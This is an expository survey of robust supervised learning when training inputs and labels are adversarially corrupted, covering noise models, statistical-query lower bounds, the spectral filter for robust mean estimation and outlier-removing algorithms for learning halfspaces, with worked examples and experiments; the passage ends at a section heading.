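# Robust learning when both inputs and labels are corrupted: filtering algorithms and their guarantees

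## Corrupted examples and what the learner is asked to do

In supervised learning, a program works out a rule from examples that come with the right answer. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. The standard theory assumes that these examples are uncorrupted. In practice, annotators make mistakes, sensors fail, and anyone who can post on a public website can insert examples into datasets collected from it. Robust learning is the study of algorithms that still find a good rule when part of the training set is corrupted. In its hardest versions, an adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels of the corrupted examples. Most of the efficient algorithms for this case are filters, which repeatedly look for a statistic that the corrupted examples have distorted, such as an average that is too large, and remove the examples responsible.

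### The problem without noise

The usual formal setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys it. An input x is a list of d numbers drawn from some distribution D, and a true classifier f labels each input positive or negative. The learner is given a class of candidate classifiers that contains f, but is not told which one is f. It receives a training set of n independent labelled examples (x, f(x)) and outputs a classifier h.

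The test error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh input from D, which is clean because the adversary corrupts only the training set. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, the test error of h is at most some target plus a small excess ε, which the learner can shrink with more data and computation. The target is zero without noise, but noise usually makes a zero target impossible.

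The class of halfspaces, or linear classifiers, comes up often. A halfspace labels an input positive if a weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds a threshold, so the boundary between positive and negative inputs is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the classifier in a given class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If the class is not too rich and the sample is large, every classifier's error rate on the sample is close to its true error rate, so the one ERM chooses is nearly the best in the class.

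### Who may change what

Random label flips are the mildest corruption. Each label flips independently with probability η, the noise rate, which must be below one half. A classifier with test error e then disagrees with a noisy label with probability η + (1 − 2η)e. This probability increases with e, so the true classifier still has the fewest expected mistakes and ERM still works, but it needs more data. For a finite class of N classifiers, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) as a sufficient number of examples for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. At η = 0.4, this is 25 times the number at η = 0.

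From here on, label noise means that an adversary flips an η fraction of the labels, choosing which ones, and leaves the inputs unchanged. Theorists also call this agnostic learning. In that formulation, they do not assume a true classifier, and the learner must achieve an error within ε of OPT, the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves on the noisy labels.

An adversary can do much more damage when it chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos shows that if the examples are picked at random and the adversary decides only whether to flip each label, ERM needs no more data than under random flips. Leaving a label unflipped saves the true classifier one mistake and saves a rival at most one, so it never helps the rival beat the true classifier. If the adversary picks the examples itself, it can flip just over half the labels in one region, and ERM gets the whole region wrong.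 A budget slightly above ε/2 is therefore enough to raise the error to ε.

Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li worked out its limits in 1993. Independently for each example, with probability η, the adversary replaces it with any input and any label. The adversary knows the true classifier and all the examples so far, but not the later draws. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, also define a strong version, in which the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing its replacements. In both versions, chance determines which clean examples are replaced.

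Huber's contamination model assumes a weaker adversary, which must fix a single distribution of bad examples in advance. Each training example comes from that distribution with probability η and from the clean source otherwise, so the adversary cannot adapt the bad examples to the training data.

At the other end stands nasty noise. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the adversary look at the complete clean sample, choose which examples to remove, and put arbitrary ones in their place. In their definition the number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with rate η. Later work often fixes a ceiling instead, as *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) does: at most an η fraction of the sample. Robust statistics has the same model under the name of strong contamination, and *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge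 Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) locates its extra power in the removal of clean points that the adversary finds inconvenient. No learner that outputs an ordinary deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η against it. (Heavy contamination, a model for training sets that are mostly bad, allows additions without this ceiling but no removals.)

Nasty noise includes both label noise and malicious noise as special cases. Neither of those two includes the other, because the label-noise adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels, while the malicious-noise adversary can replace both input and label with anything, but only in examples selected at random.

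A small dataset illustrates the differences. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the true classifier labels 6 and above positive. The candidate classifiers are all thresholds on the line. The clean sample happens to contain each number once, and η is 0.2, so about two of the ten examples are open to corruption. Where coin tosses decide which examples these are, they pick 3 and 8.

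| Noise model | One thing that can happen to the ten examples | Threshold with the fewest mistakes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | The labels of 3 and 8 flip | Between 5 and 6 | 0 |
| Label noise | The adversary flips the labels of 7 and 8 | Between 8 and 9 | 0.3 |
| Huber's model | The adversary has announced that all bad examples will be "6, negative"; two of these replace 3 and 8 | Between 6 and 7 | 0.1 |
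| Malicious noise | The adversary may write the same two examples, or suit each one to the examples before it | Between 6 and 7 | 0.1 |
| Nasty noise | The adversary deletes 6 and 7 and writes in "8, negative" twice | Between 8 and 9 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the true threshold makes two mistakes, one on each planted example. The threshold between 8 and 9 makes only one, on the uncorrupted example at 8, so ERM selects it and misclassifies 6, 7 and 8.

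The nasty adversary can also corrupt the training set without leaving any wrong labels in it. It can delete 6 and 7 and replace them with second copies of "2, negative" and "9, positive". Any threshold between 5 and 8 then fits perfectly, and the learner cannot tell from the data which one is right.

In the table, the label-flipping adversary does as much damage as the nasty one because ERM counts each mistake once, wherever the input lies. Control over the inputs therefore gives an adversary little extra power against this particular learner.

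### One bad input against one bad label

ERM would be enough if computing time were unlimited. Blanc and colleagues recall that a brute-force search for the classifier with the fewest mistakes reaches an error proportional to η under both malicious and nasty noise, for every learnable class. But the search usually takes too long to be practical. Diochnos presents a classic proof by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird that minimising mistakes is NP-hard even for classifiers that only check whether every attribute on some list is present. A class can still be learnable when ERM is NP-hard, since another method may work. But learners that must finish in reasonable time tend to replace the count of mistakes with something smoother, such as a sum of squared errors, which is where corrupted inputs start to cause problems.

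Take the ten clean examples again. Write the labels as −1 and +1, and measure each input from the true boundary at 5.5, so that the inputs run from −4.5 to 4.5. Now fit a line y = ax by least squares and classify by the sign of ax. The best slope is

a = Σxy / Σx² = 25 / 82.5 ≈ 0.30.

The slope is positive, so all ten inputs get the right label.

Flipping the label of the example at 4.5, where a flip does the most harm, lowers the sum Σxy by 9, to 16, and the slope to about 0.19. The slope remains positive, and the classifier is still right everywhere. Three flips in the worst places bring the slope to zero, and a fourth makes it negative.

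Next leave the other nine examples alone and replace the one at 4.5 by an example at M with label −1. The slope becomes

a = (20.5 − M) / (62.25 + M²),

which is negative as soon as M exceeds 20.5. At M = 100 it is about −0.008. That is a tiny number, but only its sign matters, and the classifier now gets all ten inputs wrong.

More clean data does not prevent this, because an adversary that may move inputs can always place one far enough away to outweigh the clean sample. With a hundred copies of the dataset, a thousand examples in all, Σxy is 2,500. A single flip still removes at most 9 from it, so an adversary restricted to labels needs 301 flips, about 30% of the data, to turn the slope negative. An adversary that may move inputs needs only one example, 0.1% of the data, at a distance of 2,500.

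Polynomial fits are even more fragile because they depend on a power of the distance rather than the distance itself. If we fit y = ax³ to the original ten examples, the sign of a depends on Σx³y, which is 306.25 on the clean data. Replacing the example at 4.5 with one at M labeled −1 changes the sum to 215.125 − M³. An example at 6, barely outside the range of the clean inputs, is therefore enough to reverse the classifier. This matters because many learners for richer classes fit high-degree polynomials.

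### Why most algorithms assume a known type of input

The learner can justify discarding every input beyond, say, 5 only if it knows that clean inputs do not lie there. Under an arbitrary distribution, an example at 100 may be a clean draw from a rare part of the population, and the fit should then account for it. If the learner knows that clean inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, it can detect corruption by looking for directions in which the sample variance is too large.

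There is also evidence that no efficient algorithm works without such knowledge, and halfspaces are the best-studied case. Without noise, each labelled example is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time. Random label flips can also be handled efficiently, but adversarial label noise is harder. Servedio reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that labels even 51% of a dataset correctly when some halfspace labels 99% of it correctly.

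Letting the learner return a classifier that is not a halfspace does not appear to make the problem tractable. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) identifies this freedom as the main obstacle to proving hardness and largely overcomes it. If random systems of parity constraints are hard to refute, as complexity theorists expect, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than a coin toss on every input distribution, even when some halfspace is right on all but an arbitrarily small constant fraction of the examples. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) instead derives hardness from lattice problems on which modern cryptography also relies. Both results are conditional, but they support the same conclusion from different kinds of assumptions. Because nasty noise includes label noise, the same barriers apply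 to any learner meant to handle nasty noise for halfspaces under every distribution.

If the inputs are assumed to follow a Gaussian distribution, or more generally a log-concave one (with a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially), polynomial regression reaches error OPT + ε, as *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) recounts, but it is slow. According to *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), researchers believe that any algorithm for the Gaussian case needs time at least d raised to a power of order 1/ε², which for ε = 0.1 is an exponent of order 100. Many algorithms are therefore designed for a weaker target, such as a constant multiple of the noise rate, so that they can run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

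Servedio grants that a strong assumption about D arguably goes against the spirit of Valiant's model, in which D represented an unknown and arbitrarily complicated world. The guarantees for filters depend on such an assumption, so a user has to judge whether the real data are close enough to the assumed type.

### What a statistical query lower bound shows

The belief about the exponent 1/ε² rests largely on lower bounds in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A learner in this model submits a tolerance τ and a function of a labelled example, with values between −1 and 1. It receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of up to τ chosen by an adversary, and never sees individual examples. With real data, such a query can be answered by averaging the function over about 1/τ² examples. An SQ lower bound proves that every such learner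 must either make a huge number of queries or make at least one with a very small tolerance. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) interprets this as a trade-off in which the algorithm needs either a very long running time or a very large sample.

Such a bound does not depend on an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP, and it applies to many algorithms. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) includes gradient-based methods and support vector machines among the algorithms that can be implemented with statistical queries.

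The statistical query (SQ) model does not cover every algorithm. The textbook exception is parity, the task of predicting whether the number of ones among a hidden set of bits is odd. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently while no SQ algorithm can. This exception is of little help with corrupted data, because elimination needs correct labels and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for parities with random flips. Other exceptions do tolerate noise. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, cite the recovery of a hidden signal from noisy four-dimensional arrays of side p. SQ algorithms need about p³ samples even when the arrays are symmetric, whereas a spectral method, which works from the eigenvectors of a matrix, needs about p². An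 SQ bound also does not strictly prove that a particular popular method fails. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that the standard analysis of gradient descent and certain convex programs fits inside the SQ model, but the methods themselves work on the actual data and might do better than that analysis can show.

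## The spectral filter for estimating a mean

Least squares failed in the examples above because one distant input can dominate a sum. The simplest version of this problem has no labels. An algorithm receives n points in d dimensions, subject to nasty noise at rate η, and must estimate the mean μ of the clean distribution. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and μ.

Before 2016, the worst-case error of every known efficient estimator grew polynomially with the dimension d. Two papers independently improved on this at about the same time. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) introduced the filter that later filters are based on, and its error does not depend on d. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) presented a different algorithm whose error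 grows only with the square root of log d.

The filter finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is suspiciously large, it removes points that lie far out along it and repeats the process. "Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which the filter uses to find this direction.

### Why simpler remedies fail in high dimension

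In one dimension, the median suffices. If the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1, corrupting a fraction η of them moves the median by an amount proportional to η. No estimator can do better, even with unlimited data, because an adversary can make two Gaussians whose means differ by about η look identical.

In many dimensions, discarding points that lie too far from the centre can fail to protect the sample mean. Suppose the clean points come from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, so that the true mean is zero and the variance is 1 in every direction. The squared length of a point is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so nearly every clean point lies between 97 and 103 from the mean. Suppose an adversary then replaces 1% of the sample with points at a single spot, at distance 100 from the mean. A rule that discards unusually long points keeps all of these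 replacements because their length is typical, and a stricter rule would discard clean data too. The replacements nevertheless move the sample mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

The shift is η√d in general, so in a million dimensions the same 1% would move the mean by 10. The filter starts with a distance-based pruning step, which stops an adversary from placing points arbitrarily far away, but pruning alone cannot bring the error below η√d.

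Taking the median of each coordinate separately does no better. Suppose the adversary puts its points at (1, 1, …, 1), which is also at distance 100 from the origin. The corrupted 1% of values then lie above the centre in every coordinate, which pushes each median up by about 0.013. This error is small in one coordinate, but over 10,000 coordinates the errors combine to 0.013 × 100 ≈ 1.3, slightly worse than the plain mean. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the geometric median, which minimises the sum of distances to all the points, can also have an error of order η√d.

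The Tukey median, a classical estimator from 1975, has an error of order η in any dimension. It is in effect a point close to the median of the data in every direction. However, it combines information from infinitely many directions, and computing it is NP-hard in general.

### A shifted mean leaves a trace in the variance

In the example, the corrupted points would be easy to find if we knew the right direction. Along that direction, clean points almost never lie more than 5 from the centre, while the corrupted ones lie at 100. The corrupted points also raise the variance along it from 1 to about 100, since they make up 1% of the data and each contributes a squared distance of 10,000.

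This is no accident of the example. Suppose the corrupted points, a fraction η of the sample, move the mean by δ in some direction. Then they must lie at an average distance of at least δ/η from the true mean in that direction. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so they add at least

η × (δ/η)² = δ²/η

to the average squared distance from the true mean, and for small η nearly as much to the variance. In the example δ is 1 and η is 0.01, which gives 100. The adversary there has already chosen the least conspicuous way of shifting the mean by 1, since spreading the corrupted points out along that direction would only increase the variance further.

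The inequality also gives a test for how far corruption can have moved the mean. If the variance exceeds its proper value by at most λ in every direction, the shift is at most about √(ηλ). Many corrupted points may remain, such as points scattered at distance 100 in random directions, which are practically indistinguishable from clean ones. Their effects on the mean largely cancel, so the filter does not need to solve the harder problem of identifying every corrupted point.

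The nasty adversary can also delete clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane account for this with a condition on the clean sample called stability. A sample is (η, β)-stable if, after any η fraction of its points is removed, in every direction the mean of the remaining points is within β of the true mean and their average squared distance from the true mean is within β²/η of 1. They prove that if the clean sample is stable and the largest eigenvalue of the corrupted sample's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, the corrupted sample's mean has an error of order β + √(ηλ).

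The proof splits the covariance of the corrupted sample into three parts: the spread of the surviving clean points, the spread of the corrupted points, and a term for the gap g between the two groups' means. Along the line joining the two means, the first part is at least about 1 − β²/η, the second cannot be negative, and the third is about ηg². Their sum is at most 1 + λ, so g is at most of order β/η + √(λ/η). The corrupted points shift the overall mean by ηg, so multiplying by η gives a bound of order β + √(λη).

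### The algorithm step by step

The version below comes from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017). It assumes only that the clean distribution has variance at most 1 in every direction. If the bound is σ² instead, the user divides the data by σ before running the filter and multiplies the resulting estimate by σ.

1. Discard points that lie absurdly far from the rest.
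2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and its eigenvector v. The eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and the eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
4. If the eigenvalue is at most 9, stop and return the current mean.
5. Otherwise give each point a score: the square of its distance from the current mean, measured along v only.
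6. Draw a threshold uniformly at random between zero and the highest score. Remove every point whose score reaches the threshold, and go back to step 2.

Every round removes at least the highest-scoring point, so the loop ends after at most n rounds. Each round needs only the top eigenvector, which standard methods compute quickly. The 2016 paper contains a second algorithm, which finds suitable weights for the points by convex programming, but it uses the ellipsoid method and is much slower.

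With a million points from the running example, 10,000 of them corrupted, the sample mean lies at about 1 along the direction of the attack, so the corrupted points each score 99² = 9,801. The clean points score about 2 on average, and the most extreme of them scores only about 35. A random threshold between 0 and 9,801 exceeds 35 more than 99% of the time, and the filter then removes all the corrupted points and no clean ones. Averaged over all thresholds, it removes about 200 of the 990,000 clean points. In the next round the largest eigenvalue is about 1.2, and the filter stops. The error has fallen from about 1 to about 0.1, the same as for the mean of a million uncorrupted points.

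### Why it removes more corrupted points than clean ones

A real adversary would spread its points out so that their scores overlap with those of the clean data. The filter will then inevitably remove some clean points, but the proof shows that, in expectation, each round removes more corrupted points than clean ones.

Because the threshold is uniform, the filter removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. The expected number of clean points removed is therefore the sum of the clean points' scores divided by the highest score, and the expected number of corrupted points removed is the sum of their scores divided by the same value. We still need to compare the two sums.

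Let λ* be the largest eigenvalue, which exceeds 9 or the filter would have stopped. The scores of all the points average exactly λ*, since the average squared distance from the mean along v is the variance along v. The average score of the clean points has two parts:

- their own variance along v, which is at most 2 in a large enough sample (the analysis counts a few extreme clean points as corrupted to ensure this);
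- the squared gap along v between their mean and the current mean, which is at most a constant times ηλ*, by the variance argument.

The first part is at most 2, which is less than a quarter of λ*, and the second is a tiny fraction of λ* if η is small. The clean points therefore account for at most about a quarter of the total score, so each round removes, in expectation, at least about three corrupted points for each clean one.

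An unlucky sequence of thresholds could still remove too many clean points over many rounds. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and Kane count the clean points missing from the sample plus the corrupted points still in it. The count starts at 2ηn, because the adversary deleted ηn clean points and inserted ηn corrupted ones. No round increases the count on average, and it can never be negative, so the probability that it ever reaches three times its starting value is at most 1/3. With probability at least 2/3, then, the sample never lacks more than 6ηn of its clean points, which is few enough for the single-round argument to keep applying. When the filter stops, the variance is at most 9 in every direction, so the bound from the variance argument applies to the mean it returns.

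An adversary that knows the stopping rule will keep the variance just below 9. With η = 0.01, it can then shift the mean by roughly √(0.01 × 8) ≈ 0.28, regardless of the dimension.

A filter can also use the scores to decide independently whether to remove each point, which makes the probability of failure exponentially small in ηn. Or it can reduce the weights of points instead of removing them, which makes the procedure deterministic. Diakonikolas and Kane nevertheless see practical advantages in the single random threshold. It tends to remove many points at once, and on real datasets the filter usually finishes after a few rounds, while the reweighting version may need as many rounds as there are corrupted points.

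### Guarantees and sample sizes

If the clean data are Gaussian with variance exactly 1 in every direction, the filter can use a stricter stopping rule, stopping only when the largest eigenvalue is within order η log(1/η) of 1. The 2016 algorithm also chooses its cut-off differently. It finds a distance T along v beyond which there are several times more points than expected under a Gaussian, and removes everything beyond T. Only a minority of the removed points can be clean. Such a T must exist whenever the variance is too large, because data with tails as thin as a Gaussian's everywhere could not have that variance.

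The table gives the guarantees up to constant factors. "Sub-Gaussian" means that the tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

| Clean distribution | Error of the filter | Points needed | Lowest error any algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√η | (d/η) log d | σ√η |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | η√log(1/η) | d/η², times logarithmic factors | η√log(1/η) |
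| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | η√log(1/η) | d/η², times logarithmic factors | η |

The first limit arises because a distribution with bounded variance may have a fraction η of its mass at a distance of order σ/√η, and this mass contributes order σ√η to the mean. If an adversary deletes those points, or inserts similar ones where there were none, no algorithm can detect the change from the data. The unavoidable error is smaller when the tails are thinner. If the k-th moments are bounded and the variance is 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order η^(1−1/k), and efficient algorithms achieve it.

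The sample sizes are close to what the task requires even without corruption, but they are large. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, d/η² is 100 million. With fewer points, the ordinary sampling error, about √(d/n), exceeds the error the adversary causes.

*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability (2020)* strengthens the result for heavy-tailed data, where an ordinary average is occasionally far off even without an adversary. Early guarantees for the filter on such data held only with a modest probability, such as 2/3 or 9/10. The paper proves that large samples contain a stable subset with much higher probability than earlier analyses had shown, so the unmodified filter is nearly as reliable on heavy-tailed data as an average is on Gaussian data.

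The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala uses the same connection between mean and variance but removes only extreme outliers. Once these are gone, the total variance over all directions is close to normal, so at least half of the eigenvalues must be too. The sample mean is reliable in the corresponding directions. The algorithm keeps that part of the mean and repeats the process in the other half of the space until one or two dimensions remain. The errors from successive halvings introduce the factor √log d, which is about 3 for d = 10,000. However, the method applies to any distribution with bounded fourth moments.

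### The gap between η and η√log(1/η)

In the Gaussian row of the table, the filter's error exceeds the lowest possible error by a factor of √log(1/η). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap. They prove that an SQ algorithm with error of order η must take time at least d raised to a power of order log(1/η)^(1/4). This power grows without limit as η shrinks, so no polynomial in d and 1/η can bound the time. They also give an algorithm that reaches an error of order η in time d raised to a power of order √log(1/η).

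The difficulty comes from deletions. If the adversary removes the clean points in the far tail on one side, the variance in that direction drops by an amount of order η log(1/η). The adversary can then insert points on the other side that bring the variance back to 1. By the δ²/η rule, this hides a shift of order η√log(1/η), the same order as the filter's error. In the hard cases that Diakonikolas and colleagues construct, the data look like a standard Gaussian in every direction but one, where they still match its mean, variance and several higher moments. An algorithm then has to either guess that direction or estimate moments of a still higher order m, of which there are about d^m.

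In Huber's model, where the adversary can add points but not delete any, the lower bound does not apply, and a polynomial-time algorithm reaches an error of order η. Letting the adversary delete points therefore increases the learner's computing time (at least within the SQ model) as well as its error. The loss of accuracy is small at realistic noise rates. At η = 0.01, for example, the factor √log(1/η) is about 2.1.

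### Experiments with plenty of data

The 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues contains the first substantial tests. They drew Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 points per dimension, and corrupted 10% of the points with a mixture of obvious and subtle outliers. The errors of the sample mean, distance-based pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts. The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala had far smaller errors, and the filter had the smallest, almost identical to the error of the mean of the clean points alone.

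The program they tested differed slightly from the algorithm they had analysed. A direct implementation of the 2016 filter removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its constants were too conservative. They therefore measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, and adjusted the cut-off by trial and error until the filter removed roughly a fraction η of the points.

They also tried a related filter, for covariance matrices, on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. An earlier study had found that the two main directions of variation in these data reproduce a map of Europe. Adding a small number of artificial points destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. A filter cannot distinguish a small genuine group from a small group of corrupted points,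 and the dataset contained only four people from Turkey.

### Experiments with fewer points than dimensions

Modern datasets often have as many dimensions as points, or more. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) examines this case using Gaussian data in 500 dimensions, with a tenth of the points corrupted and results averaged over five runs. The table also includes quantum entropy scoring, a 2019 variant of the filter that scores each point along all high-variance directions together instead of only the top one.

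| Estimator | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Spectral filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
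| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |

With its original threshold, the filter did more than five times worse than no filtering. The implementation stopped removing points only when the largest eigenvalue fell below 1 + 3η log(1/η), or about 1.7 here. That threshold assumes the largest eigenvalue of clean data is close to 1, which is true only when points far outnumber dimensions. In a small sample, some direction always has a large variance by chance. For n clean Gaussian points in d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))². In 500 dimensions, this is 4 for 500 points and 6.7 for 200, so the filter treated clean data as corrupted and removed points until hardly any were left. By the same formula, clean data in 500 dimensions would meet the threshold only with about 5,500 points.

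Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², whose last term is a safety margin. Both filters then performed about as well as possible. Using only the clean points would give an error of about 1.05 with 450 points and 1.67 with 180. The filters also need a value for η, but they found that the best methods were not sensitive to it as long as it was not too low. No method beat the sample mean against an adversary that only deleted points.

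The spectral filter did worse on real data. Anderson and Phillips generated 400 sentences with the word "field" in the sense of farmland and 400 in the sense of an area of study. They used four language models, including BERT and T5, to turn each occurrence into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. They then estimated the mean vector for farmland from a sample in which up to 45% of the vectors came from the other sense. The spectral filter failed badly with all four models, even with the corrected threshold. The variance of these vectors differs across directions, and the filter had only a crude estimate of their overall scale, so it had no reliable standard for excessive variance.

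Quantum entropy scoring used the same crude estimate and still nearly matched the mean of the uncorrupted vectors, but only with an extra rule that stopped it once it had removed twice the expected share of corrupted points. The same rule hardly helped the spectral filter. The results were similar on image data, where pictures of dogs were mixed in with pictures of cats. On these images, the spectral filter did no better than the sample mean, even when points far outnumbered dimensions.

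One of the best methods on the language-model vectors was a form of distance-based pruning, which makes a rough first estimate of the mean and drops the points farthest from it. This test can catch many of the vectors for the wrong sense of a word because no adversary has placed them at a typical distance from the mean. Pruning was less successful on the image data, and it was often no better than the sample mean on Gaussian data with corrupted points at the typical distance.

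## Linear classifiers: removing outliers near the decision boundary

Multiplying each input by its label turns learning a halfspace into estimating a mean. Suppose the clean inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the true hyperplane passes through its centre. If the labels are −1 and +1, replacing each example (x, y) with the vector yx leaves the positive inputs where they are and moves each negative input to the opposite point of the sphere, so all the clean vectors end up on the positive side of the hyperplane. Their mean is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so the learner can use the mean as its weight vector w and label an input x by the sign of w·x.

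As in the previous section, an adversary that controls 1% of the examples in 10,000 dimensions can shift the mean by about 1 by placing them all at distance 100 in one direction. On a sphere of radius 100, the mean of the clean vectors has length only about 0.8, so a shift in the opposite direction reverses the mean and makes the classifier wrong on almost every input.

### Averaging after outlier removal

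In *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) added a filter ahead of the averaging step, seven years before the filter for means. Given m examples, their algorithm finds the direction in which the average squared coordinate is largest. If that average exceeds 10 ln m, the algorithm removes every example whose squared coordinate in that direction exceeds 10 ln m, then repeats the search on the remaining examples. Once the largest average is no more than 10 ln m, it stops filtering and averages the remaining vectors yx. Each round removes at least 4m ln m / d corrupted examples and at most 6d ln m clean ones, so the number of clean examples lost is negligible by comparison once m is much larger than d².

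By the variance argument from the previous section, the surviving corrupted vectors can shift the mean by at most about √(10η ln m). The clean mean has a fixed length of 0.8, so the error is of order √η, up to a logarithmic factor. However, the filter's threshold is too high to catch the attack above. With a million examples, the threshold is 138, but the attack raises the average squared coordinate only to about 101.

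Log-concave input distributions may be lopsided, so the mean of the vectors yx need not be perpendicular to the true hyperplane, even without noise. After outlier removal, the mean still predicts labels slightly better than chance. Klivans and colleagues therefore add boosting, which trains many such classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them. Corrupted examples are likely to be among those given more weight. A "smooth" version of boosting limits the weight of any one example, but the effective noise rate can still rise from η to η divided by the target error. The final error is of order η^(1/3), again up to logarithmic factors.

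Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. For η = 0.01, this bound is about 0.0101, while √η is 0.1, about ten times as large. The gap arises because the variance test cannot rule out a shift of order √η when the clean variance is about 1. The test could detect smaller shifts if the clean data varied less in the directions that matter.

### Working in a band around the hyperplane

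In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) present an algorithm that improves a rough classifier in rounds. Each round uses only the inputs near the current hyperplane.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the current hyperplane makes an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) with the true one. The two classifiers then disagree on 3.2% of inputs. About 99.9% of these disagreements lie within 0.3 of the current hyperplane, in a band that contains 24% of all inputs. The learner can therefore ignore the other 76% and still correct nearly all its mistakes.

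Inside the band, the learner minimises the hinge loss, which for an example (x, y) is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ).

The loss is zero if the example lies on the correct side of the hyperplane at a distance of at least τ. On the wrong side, it is at least 1 and grows linearly with distance from the hyperplane. Unlike the number of mistakes, this loss is convex, so it can be minimised efficiently. But a distant example with the wrong label can dominate the sum of the losses, as in least squares.

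The algorithm for malicious noise works as follows.

1. Start with a unit vector w at an acute angle to the true weight vector. Any vector or its opposite will do, so the learner can try both.
2. Draw new examples and keep only those within distance b of the current hyperplane.
3. Give each of these examples a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must average at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small constant. For every unit vector w′ within distance r of w, the weighted average of (w′·x)² must be at most a constant times b² + r².
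4. Among the candidates within distance r of w, choose one that minimises the weighted hinge loss, and rescale it to length 1.
5. Reduce b, r and τ by a constant factor and return to step 2.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of one over the target error.

Step 3 removes outliers by weighting the examples. Suitable weights exist, because giving clean examples weight 1 and corrupted ones weight 0 meets the conditions. The learner does not know which examples are clean, but any weights that meet the conditions are good enough. It finds them by linear programming, with one constraint for each direction. There are infinitely many constraints, but solving the program only requires a way to find one that the current weights violate. Finding such a constraint is much like finding a top eigenvector, except that the search covers only directions close to w.

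Limiting the search in this way makes the test much more sensitive to outliers. A narrow band is thin along w and wide in all other directions. If b is 0.1, clean points in the band have a variance of only about 0.003 along w, and about 0.013 along a direction 0.1 radians away. Suppose the adversary puts mislabelled points in the band at distance 100 from the origin, in a direction v perpendicular to w. Tilting w by 0.1 radians towards v gives these points a coordinate of about 10, whose square is 100. If they make up a tenth of the band, they raise the average squared coordinate from about 0.013 to about 10, and the learner must reduce their weights almost to zero.

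If the adversary can change only labels, step 3 is unnecessary, because the inputs keep their true distribution and no direction can have excess variance. Awasthi and colleagues show that under malicious noise the algorithm fails without step 3, because distant mislabelled points in the band can outweigh all the clean examples.

### Why the final error is proportional to η

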